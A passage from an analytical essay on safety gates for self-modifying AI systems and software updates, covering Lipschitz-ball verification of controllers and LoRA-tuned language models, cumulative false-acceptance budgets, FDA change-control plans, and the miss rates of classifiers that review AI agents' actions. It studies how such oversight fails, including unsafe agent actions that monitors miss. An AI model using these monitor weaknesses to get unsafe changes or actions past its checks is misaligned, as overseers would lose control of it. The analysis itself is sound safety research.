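An accepted candidate moves the path by less than L × m/L = m, and the original path was at least m from every obstacle, so the new path can't reach one. Once L is known, the check takes about 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 milliseconds for a full simulation.

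Scrivens presents this as a strict separation between classification and verification. Where safe and unsafe candidates overlap on a classifier's measurements, the classifier can have δ = 0 only by accepting essentially nothing. The ball gate also decides from a measurement, the distance from θ₀, but this limit doesn't apply to it because no unsafe candidate has a distance below r, so there is no overlap in that range. A classifier that learned the same cutoff would make the same decisions. The proof also shows that δ is zero, which no amount of testing could establish.

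### The 240-parameter controller

Scrivens applied this gate to the robot controller from the classifier experiments. Of 5,000 random controllers, the best had a margin of 0.326 over 100 scenarios. To estimate L, Scrivens changed the parameters 300 times, took the largest effect per unit of change and multiplied it by 2.5, which gave 44.57. The radius was therefore 0.326/44.57, or 0.0073. The gate then accepted 500 of 500 random changes, and all were safe.

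These changes were about 30 times smaller than the ones used to test the classifiers. Each added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.00033 to every parameter, so its typical length was 0.00033 × √240, or 0.0051, which is within the ball's radius. The changes used to test the classifiers had a standard deviation of 0.01 and a typical length of 0.155, about 21 times the radius. The ball gate accepted none of those larger changes, although about 19% were safe. None of the smaller changes were unsafe, so a gate that accepted everything would have had the same perfect record.

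The value of L is also an estimate, and it may be too low. Scrivens derived provable bounds of 112 and 141 for controllers of this size. With L = 112, the radius would be 0.0029, and the gate would have accepted almost none of the 500 changes. The paper's claim of an unconditional δ = 0 therefore applies to a much smaller ball than the one used in this experiment.

Sampling can easily miss the direction in which a system is most sensitive. Suppose the robot's path depends on one particular combination of all 240 parameters. The largest effect among 250 random changes would typically be about a fifth of the true maximum, so multiplying it by 2.5 would give only half of the true L. Scrivens also tested 200 random points inside the ball and found them all safe, but by the rule of three, up to 1.5% of the ball could still be unsafe.

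As controllers grow, the provable ball shrinks much faster than the estimated one. Between 84 and 17,408 parameters, the provable radius fell by a factor of about 290, to 0.00003, while the estimated radius fell by a factor of less than three.

### Moving the ball

A system that stays inside one ball soon runs out of room to change. When Scrivens replaced random changes with steps chosen to improve performance, 200 accepted steps raised the score by 2.95% and moved the controller 95% of the way to the ball's edge.

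Ball chaining lets the system continue. It takes the best controller it has accepted, rechecks it on all the scenarios, measures a new margin, estimates a new L and draws a new ball around that controller. Scrivens ran a chain of ten balls five times for each task. The margins in this table come from a single run.

| Task | Average gain | Margin, first to last ball | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
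| Robot with obstacles | 10.4% in score | 0.357 to 0.050 | None |
| Reaching arm | 4.31 in reward | 2.88 to 5.61 | None |
| Reaching arm with obstacles | 3.21 in reward | 0.046 to 0.001 | 6 of 400 checks in one run |

In the second task, "safe" meant an average reward above a threshold, so any improvement in reward tends to widen the margin. This makes the margin's growth less remarkable than Scrivens suggests. In both tasks with obstacles, the margin shrank as the controller improved. In the last task, the reward stopped rising after the sixth ball. A chain like this can keep accepting smaller and smaller changes while hardly improving.

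A sound gate makes no false acceptances, so the six here mean that at least one of the 50 balls in those five runs must have been too large, most likely because the estimate of L was too low. The paper's summary table still lists ball chaining with δ = 0. (Scrivens gives an average of 1.4 false acceptances per run, which would total seven over five runs, not six.)

### Language models

Scrivens also tried the method on two language models, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original weights fixed. Scrivens counted GPT-2 as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, stayed within a limit. The margin was 16.31 and the estimated L was 0.168, which gives a radius of about 97, but Scrivens capped it at 2.53. All 50 test points inside the capped ball were safe, and 8 of 100 outside it were unsafe. If any of those eight lay within the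 uncapped radius, the estimate of L was too low.

The larger test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion parameters, and trained about 1.26 million more added by LoRA. Scrivens checked safety with ten adversarial prompts. Of 200 training steps, 158 (79%) stayed inside the current ball and needed no check. The other 42 each triggered a check and a new ball, and the model passed every check. The reported absence of violations is therefore based on 42 checks of ten prompts each.

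A second run used 50 prompts. The gate accepted 75.5% of steps without a check. The model failed 20 of the 49 checks that were run, and the final model also failed, with a score of 0.98. Either training continued after a failed check, or a step inside a ball made the model unsafe. Scrivens concludes that the guarantee doesn't depend on the choice of safety check. The method does apply to any check, but the protection it gives depends entirely on which check is used.

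It isn't clear that the guarantee applied in either run. The radius came from a margin of 1.0, which seems to be the share of prompts that the model handled safely. In that case, staying inside the ball guarantees only that the share won't drop from all of the prompts to none. A share measured on ten prompts also changes in jumps, so it has no Lipschitz constant.

Provable constants leave very little room for training a model of Qwen's size. By the formula in Scrivens's theory paper, about two training steps would fit inside a ball. This is an overestimate, because the derivation multiplies each layer's constant by those of all later layers, and the calculation omits these factors. If each of the 27 later layers could double a disturbance, the first layer's constant would be more than 100 million times larger.

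### What the 5,700-fold advantage counts

Scrivens compares a ceiling of 87 useful acceptances per million decisions for the classifier with 500,000 for a verification gate. The second figure comes from assuming that half of a million small changes fall inside the ball, not from an experiment. The comparison also counts acceptances but does not measure their value.

In the controller example, one change at the classifiers' scale moves the parameters about 21 times further than the edge of the ball, so it goes further than any number of accepted changes inside one ball. Chaining lets small steps add up, but matching one large step takes about 30 small steps in the same direction, or about 900 in random directions. Adjusted for distance, the advantage falls from 5,700-fold to between 190-fold and 6-fold. Distance also doesn't measure how useful a change is, since a small, well-chosen change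 may help more than a large random one.

For this controller, a team could instead run the full simulation on every candidate. At 410 milliseconds each, 500 candidates take under three and a half minutes. The simulation would cover the same scenarios as the ball and also accept safe changes far outside it. The ball saves substantial time only when the full check is slow.

### Where the risk comes back

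A proof moves the risk from individual decisions to the assumptions behind the proof. The specification may leave something out, as a list of 100 scenarios does not cover a 101st. An estimated constant may be too low. The checker may have a bug, or the simulator may not match the real robot.

These risks accumulate differently from a classifier's errors. Suppose a single certificate covers every candidate the gate will ever accept, and an operator is 99% sure the certificate is sound. If it is sound, the gate never errs, so the chance of never erring is at least 99%, whether the gate makes a hundred decisions or a billion. In general, if such a certificate is sound with probability q, the chance of no errors is at least q over any number of decisions.

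Chaining loses this advantage if each new ball needs a new estimate of L. If each estimate has an independent 0.001 chance of being too low, the chance that none is too low over 1,000 transitions is 0.999^1000, or 37%. At the pace of the first Qwen run, 1,000 transitions would take about 4,800 training steps. Results from the arm with obstacles suggest a worse rate, since at least one ball in 50 was unsound. At 2% per transition, the chance that 1,000 balls in a row are sound is about two in a billion.

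An operator could keep the sum of the error probabilities finite by increasing the safety factor at each transition, but this would make the balls smaller. With provable constants, the transitions would mostly share one risk, that the theorem or the program applying it is wrong, and the chance of never erring would again be close to q.

### The probability of perfection

Software engineers call q the probability of perfection. Rushby's *On the reliability of Monitored Systems* defines perfect software as software that will never fail in operation, however much it is used. This is stronger than meeting a specification, because the specification may be wrong. The probability can express an assessor's degree of belief that the software is perfect, or the share of perfect programs among all those that comparable engineering might have produced.

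Perfection also helps with the problem of shared blind spots. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) consider a system with two safety channels, A and B. Channel A is conventional and probably has faults, while B is so simple and thoroughly analysed that it may be perfect. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues explain in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* that the probability that both fail is at most A's failure probability times the probability that B is imperfect.

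This multiplication is valid even though multiplying the failure rates of two ordinary gates isn't. Both channels can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Whether B is perfect is a fixed fact about B, so it doesn't depend on which case arrives.

Suppose a classifier accepts 1% of unsafe candidates, and a simple verification gate that must also approve them has a 1% chance of being imperfect. Multiplying these probabilities gives at most a 0.0001 chance that both accept an unsafe candidate. Over 1,000 unsafe candidates, the union bound gives 10%, but the cumulative risk is at most 1% because a perfect gate accepts none of them. The assessor must still consider whether the same mistake, such as a flawed specification, could make both the classifier worse and the gate imperfect, in which case the product may be too low.

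*Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) combines evidence of perfection with evidence about failure rates in one Bayesian calculation. This can support stronger claims than only believing that the failure rate is low. In the previous section, an assessor who was 90% sure that δ was at most 0.00001 could never claim more than a 99.0% chance of no false acceptance in the next 1,000 unsafe candidates. An assessor who is 90% sure that δ is exactly zero can claim a 97.4% chance after 1,000 clean cases and a 99.96% chance after 100,000, even under the worst assumption about the other 10%.

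The weak point is the source of the 90% figure for q. Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, notes that safety-critical software should show no faults after assurance and no failures in use, so nobody can judge an assurance standard by counting the failures it prevents. The paper proposes experiments to test whether confidence in fault-freeness predicts failure-free operation. Without such evidence, q is mostly expert judgment.

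### Whether useful properties can be proved

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that no algorithm can certify that a general, self-modifying system will stay safe. The argument starts from Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Gumbau Mezquita extends this to self-modification, arguing that no algorithm can decide for every system whether its next change will preserve safety. Using a more capable AI as a supervisor only raises the same question about the supervisor.

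In 2025, Melo and colleagues proposed limiting the system to finite machines that always halt, which makes each case decidable. Gumbau Mezquita replies that checking one finite system can still take impossibly long, and that no single algorithm can decide the question for all finite configurations.

These theorems, like the self-reference limit described earlier, rule out only a gate that is right about every program. A sound gate may reject any program it can't prove safe. For example, it could accept only controllers that pass their output through a fixed speed limiter. It could then approve an endless series of different controllers without ever allowing one that exceeds the limit. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the permitted changes avoids the theorem but prevents some self-improvement. The conclusion that a system must stop changing to have a lasting certificate therefore applies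 only to unrestricted self-modification.

Another of Gumbau Mezquita's theorems shows that an unsafe system can pass any check that observes its behaviour on finitely many inputs, by behaving well on only those inputs. This is a good argument against relying on tests, but Gumbau Mezquita applies it to every verifier that finishes in finite time, including those that use proofs. A proof isn't limited to finitely many cases. With a correct L, the ball proof covers infinitely many parameter settings in one short calculation.

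Specification is probably the harder problem for large models. A collision with an obstacle has an exact definition, but it is hard to see how anyone could state "does not help users deceive people" as a theorem about a model's weights. Scrivens's experiments used perplexity, average reward and ten prompts as proxies for safety. Scrivens replies that classifiers also have a limited domain, the distribution of their training data, and that a verification gate's guarantee is at least exact within its own. That is fair, but a classifier may catch some harms that nobody specified.

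Schmidhuber defends requiring proof by arguing that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, humans can't do much either, but people often adopt useful changes without proof, and the statistical gates described earlier do so with a stated error rate. A gate that requires proof can also reject a great deal. Under proof-carrying code, the proposer must attach a proof that the gate can check quickly, and Gumbau Mezquita points out that the system must then give up safe actions whose proofs are too complex.

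Narrow properties are more promising to prove. Scrivens found that the safe radius is 37 times larger when only the controller's time constants may change than when every parameter may change. The operator could also verify ordinary software around the model, such as a rule that an agent's process can't write outside one folder. A classifier could then screen the same actions as a second channel. The two-channel bound would apply to writes outside that folder, but for every other harm the operator would still depend on the classifier's measured δ.

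## Running a gate over a finite or an indefinite deployment

An operator who promises a limit on cumulative risk has to say how long the promise lasts. Suppose the team in the running example, which submits 1,000 updates a year to its gate, promises at most a 5% chance of ever accepting an unsafe one. The team can show that at most 20% of its updates are unsafe.

### The same promise over three deployments

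For a one-year deployment, δ can be as high as 0.00025, as calculated earlier. Over five years, at most 1,000 unsafe updates should reach the gate, and the limit on δ drops to 0.00005. If the deployment has no fixed end, the team can give year j a budget of 0.05/[j(j+1)] and divide it evenly among that year's decisions. The yearly budgets total less than 0.05 however long the gate runs.

The table shows what each plan requires. The third column assumes the same Gaussian measurements as before, with Δ = 2.33, and the last column applies the rule of three.

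| Deployment | Highest δ | Useful updates accepted that year | Clean unsafe test cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.00025 | 99 | 12,000 |
| Five years, every year | 0.00005 | 47 | 60,000 |
| Indefinite, year 1 | 0.000125 | 73 | 24,000 |
| Indefinite, year 5 | 0.0000083 | 19 | 360,000 |
| Indefinite, year 10 | 0.0000023 | 10 | 1.3 million |

Over the first five years, the indefinite plan accepts about 189 useful updates and the five-year plan about 236, so leaving the end date open means accepting a fifth fewer. Over ten years, the indefinite plan accepts about 251, compared with 335 for a plan whose length is set at ten years from the start.

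### Renewing the budget every year

A team may prefer to reset its false-acceptance budget to 5% each January. If it uses the whole budget every year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one false acceptance is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, after ten years. This chance exceeds 50% in year 14.

If the chance of an error is 5% each year but errors in different years are not independent, the chance of at least one error in ten years could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. It is 5% if a single hidden fault would cause an error in every year or in none, and 50% if errors never occur in more than one of the ten years. The upper figure is the union bound, which reaches 100% after 20 years and then gives no useful limit.

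Renewing the budget each year does not cancel the risk from earlier years. Wu and colleagues also note that giving each period its own budget doesn't solve the problem of changing data. Renewal makes more sense if the team re-examines the whole system each year and removes any unsafe update it finds. The 5% then limits the chance that an unsafe update enters between two reviews. If the review misses one such update in ten, the chance that any survives a review grows by at most 0.5 percentage points a year, or 5 points in ten years. This limit applies only to unsafe updates that stay in place after a review, and the chance of ever accepting one still grows as before.

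### Options when the budget runs low

Suppose the team planned for five years at 1,000 updates a year but submits 1,300. At the same δ, its budget will run out about ten months into the fourth year.

A team that has used up its risk budget could stop accepting updates. This preserves the original limit on false-acceptance risk without any new assumption, which matters most when an error would be irreversible. But the system gets no more security fixes, and any unsafe update the gate has already accepted stays in service. A team that expects to stop should reserve part of its risk budget for urgent repairs.

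Gathering more evidence lets the gate keep accepting useful updates. To meet the year-10 limit of 0.0000023 while still accepting half of the safe updates, the gate needs a Δ of about 4.58, which takes roughly four times as many independent measurements as it uses now. That may well be practical, but an error floor can make the limit unreachable, and the team must show that the gate has met it.

The team could also narrow what the proposer may submit. If this cuts the unsafe share of permitted changes from one in five to one in 50, each decision uses a tenth as much of the budget at the same δ. A short list of permitted changes also makes it easier to design a specific test for each. But the team gives up every improvement outside the list, and it has to check that δ hasn't risen for the changes that remain. The mechanism that enforces the list is also a gate, so its errors count against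 the budget too.

Another option is a gate that relies on formal proof. If sound, it would use none of the false-acceptance budget, but it covers only harms that the team can specify exactly.

The remaining option is to drop the lifetime limit and state a risk per year. At 1% a year, independent from year to year, the cumulative risk is 9.6% after ten years and 26% after thirty. The argument for this option is that refusing updates can also be dangerous. If an unpatched system has a 3% annual chance of serious failure, and updates reduce this to 1% while adding a 1% chance of a false acceptance, updating is safer every year. The argument against it is that the cumulative risk keeps growing, which is easy to overlook when the annual figure is small. The people exposed to the risk may also have had no say in setting it.

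Gathering more evidence seems the best first choice for most teams, because the amount needed grows slowly until the gate reaches its error floor. Beyond that point, a team facing irreversible harm can keep its promise only by narrowing the set of candidates, proving properties of them, or stopping.

### Rollback and the cost of slow detection

Some false acceptances can be undone. If the team finds a bad update and restores an earlier version, the harm depends on how long the update was in service. A limit on expected harm then makes more sense than a limit on the chance of any error.

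The original gate, with δ = 0.01, accepts two unsafe updates a year on average. Suppose each causes irreversible harm K, plus harm c per day until someone finds it, which takes D days on average. The expected harm from a year's updates is then 2(K + cD). With K = 0, finding unsafe updates after 7 days instead of 90 reduces the harm by a factor of 13. The team could get the same reduction by making δ 13 times smaller, but on the Gaussian curve that would lower its useful acceptances from 400 a year to about 160.

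The delay also determines how many bad updates are in service at once. The average number is the rate at which they arrive multiplied by how long they stay (Little's law). If two arrive a year, a 90-day delay gives an average of 0.49, and a 7-day delay gives 0.04.

These figures assume that the team eventually finds every bad update. Suppose instead that it finds nine in ten after a week and never finds the rest. The missed updates accumulate at 0.2 a year, so on average two are in service after ten years. Over that decade, the missed updates are active for a combined total of about ten years, and the ones the team finds for about four months. The missed updates therefore account for about 97% of the exposure, which a median detection time of one week would not show.

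So rollback justifies a looser gate only if monitoring finds nearly all the gate's errors. A monitor that repeats the gate's tests will probably miss the same cases. K must also be small, which rules out leaked secrets, deaths and anything else that restoring a checkpoint can't reverse.

Rollback also gets harder with time. In 90 days the example gate accepts about 99 further updates, all tested on a system that contained the bad one. If the team removes only the bad update, nobody has tested the remaining system. If it returns to the last good version, it loses the 99 updates or has to retest them. Wu and colleagues' guarantee covers only state changes made through a passed test, so a partial rollback needs its own justification. They also note that restoring a checkpoint may not recover the resources the team used or the opportunities another path would have offered.

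An operator can combine both kinds of limit, with a strict lifetime budget for irreversible harm and a limit on expected harm for the rest.

### The ledger

The total of an error budget is only as reliable as the record of what has used it. Wu and colleagues set out most of the rules for such a record in their protocol.

| Entry | Rule | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts opened | Number each test before it starts, including retries and each of several candidates from one round | The true number of decisions exceeds the planned horizon |
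| Budget reserved | Save the error level permanently before any results arrive | Someone can choose the level to suit the data |
| Failed and interrupted attempts | Keep the charge | A bad candidate gets another chance for free |
| Restarts | Continue from the last attempt number | The schedule goes back to its most generous levels |
| Changes of evaluator | Keep the amount already used, and record the evidence for the new error rate | Old test results appear to support a different gate |
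| Versions compared | Record exactly which candidate and which current system the test used | The team installs something that the gate never tested |

Restarting the schedule can greatly increase the total false-acceptance allowance used. Under the schedule 0.05/[k(k+1)], 100 attempts use a total of 0.0495. If the software crashes after every tenth attempt and begins again at k = 1, the same 100 attempts use 0.45.

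In Wu and colleagues' run with the image classifier, the two tests reserved 0.025 and 0.0083 of the 0.05 budget. Both amounts, two thirds of the total, counted as used even though the second candidate failed. An earlier experiment of theirs found no candidate worth confirming and stopped before opening a test. It would have used none of such a budget, because its results could not have led to an adoption.

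A gate based on a trained classifier or a human reviewer has no test level to reserve. For these gates, the operator can add the upper confidence limit on δ to the total for each attempt. If the operator can also justify an upper limit on the unsafe share, they can add the product of the two limits instead. If the operator later changes the definition of "unsafe", the total covers only errors under the definition in force at each decision.

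### Signs that a claim of bounded risk is empty

Someone who reads a claim of bounded risk can compare it with the ledger. The claim tells the reader little if any of these is true:

- It gives an error rate per decision and never mentions how many decisions there will be.
- It says that the total is finite but not what the total is.
- The budget starts again with each year, release or restart.
- The stated δ is far below 3/n for the n unsafe cases in the test, and nothing else supports it.
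- The unsafe share comes from last year's candidates, and the proposer has been learning from rejections since then.
- It limits the unsafe share of acceptances, but presents this as a limit on their number.
- The gate has accepted almost nothing useful.
- Each new version only has to be nearly as good as the one before it.

The last of these has a long history in medicine.

### Bio-creep in medical software

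In drug development, bio-creep is the gradual slipping of standards over several approvals. It can happen because regulators sometimes approve a new treatment on evidence that it is not much worse than an existing one, even if every trial reaches the right conclusion. Feng, Emerson and Simon examined the same danger for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They considered the danger greater for software because a company can change it much more quickly than a drug. A company may also have reasons to change a product without improving it, for example to make competitors keep up with a changing product.

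In this model, the manufacturer proposes a new version at each step, and an automatic policy tests it on data collected since deployment. Each version has two scores, sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). A new version is acceptable compared with an old one if neither score is more than 5 percentage points lower and at least one is higher.

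Feng and colleagues compared six policies, with 50 simulated runs in each setting. The first setting was the gradual decline described earlier, in which each proposal lost more on one score than it gained on the other. In the second, proposals improved for 15 steps and then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. In the third, every proposal was 4% better than the current version on both scores. The table shows sensitivity, and specificity followed the same pattern.

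| Policy | Accepts a new version if it is acceptable compared with | Gradual decline, final | Alternating, final | Large improvements, average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Nothing (accepts everything) | Not reported | 71.1% | 79.0% |
| Reset | The latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| Baseline | The original version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| BAC | Every approved version, with an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
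| BABR | As for BAC, but proven improvements earn more budget | 77.7% | 79.9% | 75.7% |
| Fixed | (Accepts nothing) | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |

Reset failed in the first setting, where it approved about nine updates and both scores ended about seven points below where they started. Baseline failed in the second setting, where it approved about 42 updates and, at the worst point, its last 15 steps contained an average of 6.3 bad approvals. The original version had a sensitivity of only 69.7%, so a proposal could be much worse than the current software and still pass.

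The BAC policy avoids both failures because a new version must be acceptable compared with every previously approved version. If the tests make no errors, neither score can fall more than 5 points below its highest approved value, however many updates follow. Under Reset, each approval allows a further drop of up to 5 points.

BAC and BABR made no bad approvals in the first two settings, though with 50 runs this is consistent with errors in up to 6% of runs. In the third setting, BAC's average sensitivity was 1.8 points below Reset's, because it was slower to accept good updates. (The paper's text mentions a 4% gap between the final versions under BABR and Reset, but its results table shows no such gap.)

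The BAC budget limits errors only over the latest 15 steps, so it is more like a budget renewed each year than a lifetime limit. Feng and colleagues conclude that neither policy can control errors indefinitely without a large loss of performance. They suggest that human experts could do a full analysis every couple of years while an automatic policy handles the updates in between.

They also tested conditions that change over time. When the ranking of the versions kept changing, BAC sometimes approved a version that was only temporarily better. The final sensitivity under BAC was 63%, compared with 77% for software that never changed. They recommend checking that the ranking is reasonably stable before using either policy.

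AI agents that modify themselves can deteriorate in a similar way. In Gao and colleagues' experiments on TRUST, the greedy gate's largest drop from an earlier score averaged 4.96 points, about a hundred times the average for TRUST. Most of that drop probably comes from accepting updates based on noisy scores, since a greedy gate isn't designed to accept losses.

### What the FDA asks for

Under the US FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can submit a plan describing the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their effects. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each. In a webinar on the 2024 edition, published as the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), officials stressed that such plans are optional and said that a plan should assess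 the impact of its changes collectively as well as individually.

The FDA (2024) recommends that a plan include only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. It also recommends testing each new version against both the original device and the last modified version. This combines the Baseline and Reset policies and guards against a gradual decline below the original device's performance.

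Comparing each version with both the original device and the previous version may not prevent a decline from a later peak, depending on the acceptance criteria in the plan. Suppose the original device scores 70%, updates raise the score to 80%, and the criteria tolerate a loss of 2 points. Five more updates could then each lose 2 points and return the score to 70%, and all five would pass both comparisons. Also comparing each version with the best earlier one would block the second of these five updates.

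If a change fails its test, the manufacturer should record the failure and not make the change. It may test again if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. Retesting is sensible engineering, but it counts as another attempt under an error budget. If every failed candidate got one retest at the same level without counting it against the budget, the total error could nearly double.

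The FDA also limits creep from one product to the next. Manufacturers often get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has an authorized plan, the comparison must use the version from before any changes under that plan, so a series of small losses in one product can't become the standard for another.

*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices authorized between 2023 and 2025 (5.4%) had one of these plans. Of those plans, 72% reported all four elements the researchers looked for. The researchers regard the low use as a missed opportunity to improve devices. It also means there is little practical experience of approving long series of updates this way.

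### Releases and actions at AI developers

If a developer judges the risk of each model release separately, as Anthropic does in its system cards, risk accumulates in the same way as it does when a budget is renewed. Suppose each release judged safe enough has an independent 1% chance of being unsafe. At the earlier rough estimate of twenty releases a year, the chance of at least one unsafe release would be 18% after one year and 63% after five.

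Keeping the five-year risk to 5% would require a risk of about 1 in 2,000 per release. No developer could establish that by counting errors, because it would take about 6,000 releases without an error, or 300 years at this pace. Developers therefore have to justify each release by what the model can do and how well the safeguards work. Even if the chance of a wrong judgment stays the same, the expected harm can grow as models become more capable.

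A developer could still set an annual limit on risk, have assessors estimate the chance that they are wrong about each release, and count those estimates toward the limit. The estimates would be rough and might seem more precise than they are. But without numbers, nobody can tell whether twenty releases that each seem "very unlikely" to cause a disaster carry an acceptable total risk for the year.

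The published miss rates for single actions are 17% for Anthropic's classifier and about 10% for OpenAI's reviewer. To keep the annual chance of any false acceptance to 5%, a gate could receive on average only one unsafe action every three and a half years at a 17% miss rate, or one every two years at a 10% miss rate. Neither limit is realistic for a gate that reviews an estimated 170,000 actions a year.

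These gates can still greatly reduce expected harm. If real cases resemble the test cases, the gates stop more than four in five unsafe actions, and a team can reverse many of the others. But some actions can't be undone, such as sending a password outside the company or deleting the only copy of a file. For those, an operator would do better to remove the agent's permission than to rely on a reviewer with a 10% miss rate.
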